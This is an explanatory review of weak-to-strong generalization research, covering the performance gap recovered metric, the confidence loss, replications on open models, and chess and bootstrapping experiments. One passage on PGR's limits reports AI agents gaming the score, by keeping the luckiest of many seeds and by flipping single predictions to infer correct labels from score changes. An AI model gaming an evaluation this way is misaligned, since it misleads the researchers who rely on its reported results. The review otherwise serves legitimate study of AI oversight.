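# How well weak supervision trains strong models in classification, chess, reward modeling and reinforcement learning

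## How is supervision across a capability gap tested and scored?

In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a capable AI model on labels or rewards from a less capable one. If the capable model then outperforms the model that taught it, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. The setup stands in for a problem they expect with future AI. Developers shape today's models largely with human judgments, by having people write sample answers or pick the better of two. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad. The founding study, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether such code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so any training signal from that reviewer would contain mistakes. Anthropic's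 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises nearly the same concern and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

Supervision of superhuman models is hard to test directly, because if people cannot judge a model's work, they cannot score the experiment either. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks where researchers already have the right answers.

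### The training vocabulary

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls everything after pretraining "post-training". One common form is finetuning, where developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Each example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should give. Ground truth means the labels that researchers take as correct. The ground truth for a science question is the right answer, but for a question of taste, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, it is whatever the human labeler chose, and another labeler might have chosen differently.

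A reward model scores responses. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person picks one of two responses to the same request, and it learns to score the chosen response higher. The difference between the two scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1, is the predicted probability that the person prefers one response to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model to train a second model, the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A weak judge can therefore harm both the comparisons that train the reward model and the rewards that train the policy.

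### Three training runs

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models.

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. It then labeled examples that it had not seen in training, and its predictions are the weak labels.
2. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They finetuned the same large pretrained model on ground truth, to find out how well it can do with correct labels. This is the strong ceiling.

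All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against ground truth.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related examples, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half so that the supervisor could not label from memory. The supervisor's labels on these tasks were probabilities. If it gave a statement a 70% chance of being correct, the student trained toward 70%. The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained beforehand, with the largest using about ten million times the computing power of the smallest. The supervisor was smaller than the student, but it was less weak than its name suggests because it had been trained for the task on correct labels for its own half of the data.

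Ground truth leaked into the project indirectly, because the researchers checked their students against it many times while developing their methods. Nobody could do this with a truly superhuman model. To limit the leakage, they kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), later work adopted the same three-run pipeline. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026.

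### Copying the supervisor, or drawing on what the student knows

There is good reason to expect no gain from naive finetuning, which means training on the weak labels as they are, because it rewards the student for matching its supervisor even when the labels are wrong. Where the supervisor errs in a predictable way, a student that predicts the error gets a better training score than one that answers correctly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive finetuning should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that reran the experiment on openly available models, concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting the weak labels.

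Optimism about weak supervision is based on pretraining. A large model may already be able to tell true answers from false ones, or positive reviews from negative ones, before it sees any weak labels. The labels then only have to indicate which ability the task requires. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation.

Suppose a small supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and repeatedly gets sarcastic ones wrong. A student trained on these labels could use the true rule, which it has more or less learned already and which matches most of the labels. Or it could learn to get the sarcastic reviews backwards, which matches the labels better but is a less natural rule. EleutherAI describes this in terms of prior belief. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule, but the student's prior favors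 the true one. Which rule the student follows should depend on how much it trains and how easily it can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. It can also copy some errors and correct others.

The student may also learn new things about the task from the supervisor, which has seen correct labels that the student has not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) separates this teaching from elicitation by sorting test questions according to whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling model each got them right. Students correctly answered an average of 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right, where a correct answer must come from something other than the supervisor's answer. They got 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.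 This second figure probably overstates the teaching, because each question has only two possible answers, so a student that differed from the ceiling model at random would also get some of these right.

### The performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks. Guessing gets 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task and close to nothing on a chess puzzle with thirty legal moves. Burns and colleagues therefore measured the student against the two other models, as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

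PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling 90% and the student 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR can also fall below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor, or occasionally rise above 1 if it beats the ceiling.

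PGR is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Suppose the supervisor scores 88%, the ceiling 90% and the student 89%. PGR is again 0.5, but a one-point measurement error in the student's score would turn it into 0 or 1. Errors of that size are common. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score about one point above or below that by chance. With the 30-point gap of the first example, the same error would move PGR by only 0.03. If there is no gap, the formula divides by zero, and if the supervisor beats the ceiling, the result has no sensible meaning, so *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all of its models were nearly perfect. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the gap between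 them was substantial. A single task with a tiny gap can also produce a PGR extreme enough to dominate an average across many tasks. The median, which Burns and colleagues used for the language tasks, is less sensitive to such values.

Even a precisely measured PGR leaves out how often the student is wrong. The three invented cases below share a PGR of 0.5.

| Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR | Student's error rate |
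|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 96% | 97% | 98% | 0.5 | 3% |

Anyone deciding whether to rely on the student would care far more about the last column than about the PGR. Equally good students can also have different PGRs. A student that scores 85% under a ceiling of 90% has a PGR of 0.83 if its supervisor scored 60%, but 0.5 if its supervisor scored 80%. PGR is therefore an unreliable guide to which supervisor to use, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in PGR between its weak models gave no meaningful insight.

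The formula also leaves out the strong model's zero-shot baseline, which is the score it gets from a prompt alone, with no training on the task. If that baseline were 80% in the first invented example, the student's 75% would mean that weak supervision had made the model worse, even though PGR would still be 0.5. The formula also doesn't account for the option of training the strong model directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, which compares the student's error with that of a strong model trained directly on this small labeled set. If the directly trained model does better, using a weak supervisor had no benefit.

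A student could in principle score above the strong ceiling. Across 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that training on ground truth raised the strong model 11.2 points above its starting accuracy. They estimated that a student combining all the correct answers of that trained model and its supervisor would gain 14.1 points. This estimate is generous, because the student would have to pick the right model's answer on every question. A PGR of 1 means that the student matched the strong model trained on these correct labels, though it might still score higher by combining both models' correct answers.

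PGR also depends on the test data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on data that differed from the supervisor's training data. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, so a high PGR on familiar data is weak evidence of how the student will do on unfamiliar data.

Finally, people or programs can raise a PGR score without improving the training method. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods and let them submit predictions for PGR scoring an unlimited number of times. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, then kept the copy that happened to score best and built on it. Others flipped a single prediction and inferred the correct label from whether PGR rose or fell. Human researchers face a milder form of this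 risk when they repeatedly tune a method against the same test set.

PGR is still useful, but only for measuring how far the student got from its supervisor's performance toward the ceiling, which it does reasonably well when the gap is wide. It should be reported with the three raw scores and, ideally, the zero-shot baseline.

### The settings to compare

Burns and colleagues applied the three-run design to three kinds of task. The largest group is 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics and common sense to the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned each dataset into a yes-or-no classification task, for instance by asking whether a proposed answer to a question is correct.

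For chess, the model is given the moves that led to a puzzle position from lichess.org and must write the best next move. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the puzzle's solution. The weak label is the single move the supervisor gives the highest probability, and the probabilities are not included.

The reward modeling task uses OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT. The model sees a conversation with two possible replies and predicts which one the human labeler preferred. This is the closest of the three tasks to how developers align their products.

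The 2023 study did not test the fourth setting, reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately reward models predict human choices, but left to future work whether a policy can safely be trained against a reward model that was itself trained with weak supervision. A reward model could do well on a fixed set of comparisons and still be a poor thing to optimize against, because a policy writes its own responses and training pushes it toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates.

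The evidence on reinforcement learning therefore comes from other studies, many of which use different scores. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), for example, finetunes a strong student on a weak model's written reasoning and reports a "reasoning gap recovered". The formula has the same form as PGR, but the ceiling is the performance of the same student trained with reinforcement learning. A score of 0.5 means that weak supervision closed half the gap between the weak model and that ceiling. The study does not test the weak model as a source of rewards.

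## How well do strong models learn classification from weak labels?

In the founding study, by Burns and colleagues, weak supervision worked best on classification. Other groups have since repeated the classification experiments on openly available models. Four of the study's 22 classification datasets cover moral judgment, such as whether an excuse for not doing something is valid. The others cover common sense about physical and social situations, reading comprehension, school science, grammar, the sentiment of film reviews and tweets, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

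### From multiple choice to yes or no

In the datasets converted from multiple choice, each yes-or-no item pairs a question with one candidate answer. The two invented items below follow the format of SciQ, one of the science datasets.

| Question | Proposed answer | Ground truth | Weak label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? | Carbon dioxide | 1 (correct) | 0.7 |
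| Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? | Oxygen | 0 (incorrect) | 0.6 |

In the second row, the supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.6. The weak label keeps that probability instead of rounding it to 1, so it trains the student much less strongly toward the wrong answer.

Burns and colleagues kept as many right answers as wrong ones for each question. Where one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped random items from that class until the two were equal. They therefore knew in advance that half the answers were "yes", and one of the training methods below uses this fact.

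A language model's output layer normally gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The researchers replaced it with a layer that has two outputs, for correct and incorrect, and finetuned the models for two passes through the data. They decided when to stop by checking the student against weak labels on held-out examples, without using ground truth.

### Naive finetuning

Students outperformed their supervisors at almost every combination of sizes. The median PGR across the datasets was above 20% even for the widest gaps, where the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor. For the largest students, the median was often above 50%.

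PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is more surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. It is also encouraging for the oversight problem, since a method that got worse as the gap widened would be of little use for supervising systems far more capable than people. Still, PGR was only 20% to 30% at the widest gaps, so naive finetuning left most of the strong model's advantage over its supervisor unused.

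Some of that loss came from training for too long, as the students gradually picked up their supervisors' errors. When Burns and colleagues used ground truth rather than weak labels to choose when to stop training, PGR was about 10 percentage points higher. They looked for a way to keep that gain without ground truth.

### The confidence loss, step by step

A loss is the penalty that training tries to make small. In naive finetuning the penalty is the cross-entropy between the student's probability and the weak label. For a student probability *p* and a target *y*, it is

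CE(*p*, *y*) = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

This is smallest when *p* equals *y*, so training pulls the student toward whatever number the target holds. The confidence loss adds a second target, which is the student's own current answer:

Loss = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *w*) + α · CE(*f*, *h*)

Here *f* is the student's probability for an item, *w* is the weak label, and *h* is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Setting α = 0 gives naive finetuning.

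The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α)*w* + α*h*. Suppose the student gives the oxygen item, which has a weak label of 0.6, a probability of 0.2. Oxygen is the wrong answer, so the student's rounded answer of 0 is correct.

| α | Blended target | Effect on a student at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | Moves it to the wrong side |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | Makes it slightly less sure, but still right |
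| 0.75 | 0.15 | Makes it surer of the right answer |

Burns and colleagues set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. At 0.75, the weak label can shift the target by at most 0.25, so it can never outweigh the student's rounded answer. If the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, training therefore makes the student more confident in its mistake. The method assumes that the student is right in most disagreements, which is a reasonable assumption for a model that knows far more than its supervisor but a poor one for a model that knows only slightly more.

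α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, which helps keep the student from reinforcing its initial beliefs. The student learns what the task is from the weak labels before its own answers affect training.

The second detail is the threshold for rounding, which Burns and colleagues set for each batch of 32 items so that exactly half of the student's probabilities lay above it. The 16 highest became 1 and the 16 lowest became 0. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that gave every item a probability between 0.55 and 0.9 early in training would have all of its answers rounded to 1, and the added term would push it toward answering "correct" to everything.

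This rule only makes sense if about half of the items are correct. In a batch where 29 of the 32 answers are correct, it would round at least 13 correct ones to 0. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion of correct items from the supervisor's predictions, but a weak supervisor may get this wrong too. They report that balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but significantly improved results in a few. They also found that confidence losses performed poorly when the data was very unbalanced or when they left out the balancing.

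Many oversight tasks have unbalanced data. Someone training a model to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and may not know how many are malicious. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods that train without correct labels for the task itself, but did not test the confidence loss. No method was reliable on unbalanced training sets, and the researchers argue that the balanced datasets common in this research make methods look better than they are.

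### What the confidence loss achieved

The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. According to Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor comes close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 does better still when trained on correct labels.

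The confidence loss also reduced the problem of training for too long. When the gap between the weak and strong models was wide, using ground truth to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. This fits the arithmetic above, since a small student has less knowledge of its own to rely on when it disagrees with the supervisor. Anyone using the confidence loss therefore has to judge whether the student is far enough ahead of the supervisor for it to help. The researchers knew the size of both models in these experiments, but the size of the gap between a human supervisor and a student would be uncertain.

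### Differences between the 22 datasets

Results on individual datasets varied widely around the median of nearly 80%. On many datasets, students trained with the confidence loss recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. On others, the loss did little or made the student worse. Burns and colleagues report that this happened when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and on datasets where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels. On those datasets, the strong ceiling is a poor upper limit on performance, and it is a mistake to trust the larger model's own answers.

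It is hard to say which subjects suit weak supervision, because Burns and colleagues published the results for individual datasets only as charts and, for confidentiality, replaced the datasets' names with numbers. The charts show that results vary a great deal, but not whether, for instance, models did worse on moral judgment than on science. A high score also doesn't always mean that training on weak labels achieved something difficult, because the largest models could already do many of these tasks well from a prompt with a few examples.

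### Do the gains appear in other models?

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a much smaller pair. The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion. EleutherAI used the original 22 datasets, counted SciQ twice (with and without a supporting passage), and added two more, for a total of 25. It dropped three of the moral judgment datasets and one science dataset because of near-perfect scores. PGR was positive on all the other 21.

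This is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models, but two differences in method affect how the numbers compare. EleutherAI's standard training already included the confidence loss, with α at 0.5, so the result on 21 datasets is not for naive finetuning. EleutherAI also calculated PGR from a different score, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A student that ranks the items well but gives them all too high a probability would lose accuracy without lowering this score.

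Goel and colleagues ran a larger replication on newer models in 2025, again with the confidence loss. They paired each of four supervisors, with roughly one to three billion parameters, with each of three students of seven to nine billion, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained every pair on 15 of the original datasets. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the strong ceilings 86.3%, which implies a PGR of about 46%. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the student beat the supervisor on every dataset.

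The gain looks smaller in the raw scores than in the PGR. The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of items and the students on 17.5%, so weak-to-strong training cut errors by about a sixth.

Replications on other datasets are less favorable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes seven text classification tests on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Meditron, a family of medical models. In five tests, the model predicts how positive an Amazon review is. In two of these, the supervisor labeled reviews by the same people who wrote its training reviews, and in the other three it labeled reviews by different people. In the two medical tests, the supervisor trained on Indian exam questions and then labeled American ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

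| Test | Student | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Strong ceiling | PGR, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, same reviewers | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 31% |
| Reviews, same reviewers | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.7 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 53% |
| Reviews, new reviewers | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 11% |
| Reviews, new reviewers | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 30% |
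| Reviews, new reviewers | Qwen2.5 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 50% |
| Medical exams | Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 18% |
| Medical exams | Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 36.4 | 18% |

Naive finetuning produced a positive PGR in all seven tests, but most of the gains were tiny. In the first two rows, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is under two points, so a PGR of 53% is a gain of less than one point of accuracy. Only Qwen2.5 14B improved on its supervisor by a large margin, 4.6 points.

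### Does the confidence loss help at smaller gaps?

The replications give little support for using the confidence loss on models of this size. EleutherAI found that it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but two tests that account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The count alone would pass that threshold, since a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 only about 1% of the time. The tests differ from the count probably because the confidence loss's shortfalls on the other five datasets were large compared with many of its gains.

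EleutherAI also tried two variations. One used the student's own unrounded probability as the second target, and the other trained the student only on items for which its predictions were still uncertain. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Relabeling the training data with the finished student and training a fresh copy on the new labels had no consistent benefit either.

In the table above, the confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning in six of the seven tests, by 0.03 to 0.6 points. These differences are small, and the rule of rounding half the answers up does not directly apply because the tests are not balanced yes-or-no tasks. Even so, the results give no reason to prefer the confidence loss.

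These results are consistent with the original one, which came from a far wider gap between supervisor and student. EleutherAI estimates that computing power grows roughly with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, its student used about 250 times as much as its supervisor, while the largest model in the founding study used about ten million times as much as the smallest. The original charts also show that the confidence loss made little difference at the sizes EleutherAI used. The widest gap in the later tests, between the half-billion-parameter supervisor and Meditron 70B, is about 20,000 times by the same estimate. The loss made no difference there either, but that supervisor may have been too poor for any method to work. The 2023 experiments are therefore still the only evidence for the rise from 25% to nearly 80%.

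### Where the gain shrinks or disappears

On the medical questions, the supervisor was right about a quarter of the time, roughly the same as guessing among four options, so its labels contained almost no information about the answers. Meditron 70B reached only 27.6% accuracy with these weak labels, compared with 36.4% with correct labels. Weak labels can show a strong model which task to perform, but only if they are right noticeably more often than chance.

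Goel and colleagues had a related problem with three additional, weaker supervisors, which they tested at first but left out of their averages. On some tasks, weak-to-strong training with these supervisors made the student less accurate than it had been before. In these cases, the supervisor knew less about the task than the student already did. PGR may still have been positive, since it doesn't take the student's starting accuracy into account. The researchers also dropped HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing the most likely continuation of a story or description, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60% on it. The 46% therefore covers only supervisors and datasets that they had already found suitable.

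The clearest failures come from image classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a classifier built on a much stronger vision model. On ordinary photographs like those AlexNet had trained on, the supervisor's accuracy was 54.9% and the student's was 66.8%. The ceiling, which is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, was 74.5%, so the PGR was about 61%. With the same two kinds of model, the student gained little or nothing over its supervisor when the supervisor had to label images from unfamiliar sources. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the supervisor scored 43.8%, the student 46.8% and the ceiling was 94.8%. For satellite images from a different period, the student scored 25.7%, slightly below its supervisor's 26.2%, and the ceiling was 59.7%.

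## Why are the chess results weaker?

In the founding study, larger students recovered more of the gap on classification tasks but less of it on chess puzzles. The puzzles differ from the classification tasks in the form of their answers, their labels and the skill they require, so the original experiments could not show which difference was responsible. Later chess experiments narrow down the cause somewhat.

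### Finding the best move

Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. The model read only the list of moves leading up to each puzzle, so it had to work out where every piece stood. In one of the easier examples, White has just moved a rook to c1 and the right reply is "Qxc1+", in which Black's queen takes the rook and gives check. The move works even though White can take the queen, because Black then gives checkmate with a rook.

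The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct moves and then labeled another 50,000 for the student. The test used 5,000 more puzzles. Each label was a single move without a probability, so the labels didn't show when a choice was close, such as between moves with probabilities of 35% and 33%.

The students' pretraining data already included many chess games between players with Elo ratings of 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a player usually scores about three-quarters of the points against an opponent rated 200 lower.) The moves in these games were often not the best ones, so a pretrained model that continues an unfinished game predicts what a fairly good player would do next. This ability helps with puzzles, but solving a puzzle requires finding the best move.

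### Larger students gained less

PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, because the strong ceiling kept rising while the accuracy of weakly supervised students leveled off. Judging by the curves, the largest students may even have done slightly worse than smaller ones.

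Burns and colleagues also found that a strong student trained on a much weaker supervisor's labels sometimes solved fewer puzzles than its zero-shot baseline. PGR does not reveal this loss.

A newer experiment had more mixed results. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also used Lichess puzzles and single-move labels, but with two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3. They described each position as a list of pieces and squares instead of a list of moves. Without training, the models scored about 0% in this format, often because they did not write a valid move. The researchers therefore trained each supervisor on 10,000 correctly labeled puzzles, then trained each student on 50,000 weak labels. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved and the PGR calculated from the other columns.

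| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Naive finetuning | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 1B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% |
| OLMo2 13B | OLMo2 1B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.9 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95% |

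Like the 2023 students, the OLMo2 students stayed under 40% while their ceilings rose above 50%. The Qwen3 students did not follow this pattern. The largest recovered nearly the whole gap between its supervisor and its ceiling, even though the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles.

Part of that recovery was probably easier to achieve than it looks. The supervisors had trained on far fewer puzzles than the students, which explains some of the gap. When Qwen3 0.6B itself trained on 50,000 correct labels, its score rose from 6.9% to 14.9%. The students also had to learn the answer format. Qwen3 1.7B solved 1.7% of puzzles after training on 5,000 correct labels and 18.6% after 10,000, a jump that suggests it was still learning how to write a move. A wrong move can teach the format about as well as a right one. In the 2023 experiment, the format matched the pretraining data, so the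 labels helped less in this way.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with three smaller ones, a method called bootstrapping.

1. The weak supervisor labels 50,000 puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trains on these labels.
2. That model labels 50,000 new puzzles, and a third, larger model trains on them.
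3. The third model labels another 50,000 puzzles for the largest model, the final student.

In bootstrapping, only the first supervisor trains on correct labels. The method raised PGR, most for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on classification and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR in those two settings did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less reason to avoid a large step. This is only part of an explanation, because bootstrapping should help even when PGR is the same for small and large gaps. For example, if a supervisor scores 20%, the final student's ceiling is 60% and every step recovers 40% of its gap, one direct step takes the student to 36%. With an intermediate model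 whose ceiling is 40%, the first step reaches 28% and the second about 41%. The weak results in these two settings therefore suggest that the intermediate models' labels were less useful than their accuracy implied, perhaps because they repeated mistakes copied from the first supervisor.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a similar chain through the Qwen3 models. With naive finetuning, the chain added 3.1 points for the 4B student, 0.5 for the 8B student and 1.0 for the 14B student, compared with training each directly on the smallest model's labels. The chain had little left to add for the two larger students because direct training had already recovered most of the gap.

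The chain helped more when the researchers filtered the labels. They trained a small network on puzzles with known answers to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether its move was correct. Each student then trained only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. For the 14B student, filtering raised the score from 38.1% to 44.1%, and filtering at every step of the chain raised it to 48.2%, both above the "ceiling" of about 40%. But the filter depends on having correct answers to similar puzzles, and supervisors of superhuman models might not have them.

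### Training only on easy puzzles

A weak chess supervisor gets more of the easy puzzles right than the hard ones, so removing all of its mistakes would leave labels mostly for easy puzzles. Burns and colleagues tested whether such labels are enough by training models only on correct labels for easy puzzles.

Lichess puzzles have Elo ratings too, based on how well people do on them. The researchers set six upper limits on the ratings of the training puzzles, from 800 to 1300, and used 50,000 puzzles for each limit except the lowest, which had 25,000. They then tested the models on all puzzles and, separately, on those rated at least 2000.

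On the full test set, the models beat the zero-shot baseline even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or below. They often improved on puzzles well above their training range, up to ratings of about 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, they matched the baseline or did slightly worse. The training shifted them toward the kind of puzzle they had practiced.

The ratings measure how hard a whole puzzle is for people, but the models had to find only the first move. A puzzle that is hard for people may also be easy for a model, or the reverse. These mismatches make the ratings a less accurate guide to which puzzles are easy or hard for the models, but they would not by themselves explain why the benefit vanished at the top. The supervisor's mistakes cannot explain it either, because every label was correct.

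This limit also affects how to read the gains from filtering. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter favored puzzles with lower ratings, and the scores are averages over all test puzzles, so a higher score does not show that the student solved more of the hard ones. The largest student scored 35.9% when trained with unfiltered labels on puzzles of the same difficulty, below the 38.1% from a random selection, so easier puzzles alone did not produce its gain. When trained on the filtered puzzles with the official answers, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. The gain came from using puzzles that the supervisor could solve, with labels that were about 95% correct. The strong ceiling came from training on a random set of puzzles, so a student trained on better-chosen puzzles could pass it.

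### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In one case, chess models have also surpassed the players they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models from scratch on human games from Lichess, one on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and learned only to predict the next characters in a written list of moves. The researchers then estimated the models' ratings from 300 games each against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strengths.

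The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The first two surpassed their training players only when the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves, was low. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it predicted for that move, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely one.

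This matters because a perfect imitator reproduces the average of its teachers. If *k* players contribute equally to the data for a position *x*, and player *i* chooses move *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*), the model learns

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose ten players face the same position, four find the best move and the other six each make a different mistake. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but every time at a temperature near 0. If five of the six make the same mistake, however, that mistake is the most common move, and the model plays it every time at a temperature near 0.

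Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this vote in 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that others would not make.

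The researchers think the third model failed because players rated up to 1500 vary their moves less. Moves were less varied in the data with the higher rating limit, at least in positions common enough to measure. Another possible explanation is that a model this small, reading only a list of moves, cannot play much better than 1500 whoever it learns from. Three models are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

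Maia, a set of nine networks that imitate human players, showed the same effect in 2020. According to CSSLab (2020), which built Maia, each network learned from 12 million games in a single rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each network plays above its band and compares playing against one to facing a committee.

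Later work supports the requirement that mistakes differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made errors independently. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers built this independence into the simulation, and they point out that real people often share misconceptions.

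### Weighing the explanations

Chess positions allow many possible moves, which makes it harder for a student to benefit from disagreeing with its supervisor. A student that rejects a bad move may choose another bad one, whereas rejecting a wrong label on a yes-or-no question always gives the right answer. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors in chess, just as in classification. But with the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed flat as students grew, so the extra disagreement brought no overall gain. The confidence loss also couldn't be used in its original form, because its balancing step is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

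Open-ended answers are also harder to score because a puzzle can have more than one good move, but the scoring accepts only one. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to check filtered labels that the dataset counted as wrong, Stockfish often rated those moves above the official answer. Accepting only one move lowers the measured accuracy of every model, including the ceiling model, so it is unlikely to explain a falling PGR.

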